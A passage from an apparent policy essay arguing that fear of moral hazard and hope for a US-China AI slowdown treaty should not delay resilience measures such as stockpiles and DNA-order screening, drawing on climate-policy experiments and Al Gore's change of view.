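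The results apply only partly to the pace of AI development, which a few executives and officials decide. Most of the participants were ordinary people who had read a short text, although one of the six carbon-tax experiments used people involved in policymaking. AI executives also profit from going faster, so they have more use for an excuse than someone taking a survey does. On the other hand, Coleman and colleagues found that training people in probability lowered their estimates of extinction risk without changing their priorities, so reassuring the public about AI may not change its views on policy much either.

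Fear of moral hazard can also do harm. In an experimental game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), players had to contribute money to avert a simulated climate disaster, and one player, the policymaker, could also use geoengineering. The other players kept contributing when it was used, but policymakers expected them to stop and so held back a measure that would have made everyone better off. People who oppose spending on resilience because they think it would weaken the pressure for a halt to AI development may be making the same mistake.

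### Waiting for a treaty

The displacement can also go the other way, if people put off preparing because they hope for an agreement. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that relying on adaptation to climate change was a kind of laziness. He later said he had been wrong not to see that the world needed both adaptation and emission cuts. By then governments had signed two climate treaties, but emissions had continued to rise and poor countries had built few of the defences they needed.

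Something similar could happen with AI. A health ministry that expects the United States and China to agree on a slowdown has less reason to pay for a stockpile this year. In the table above, starting six months late cancels everything defenders would gain from a year at half speed, and they end up further behind if the slowdown never comes. Both presidents have dismissed Amodei's proposal, so a ministry would be unwise to count on a slowdown.

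There is little sign so far that hope for a treaty is holding back preparation. The United States has put some defences in place without one. According to Mowshowitz, it had a national policy on screening orders for genetic material by late November. Most of what remains undone, such as the respirators and the repairs to open-source software, was already undone before anyone proposed slowing frontier AI development. A lack of money and staff better explains the delay, and a slowdown would not supply either.
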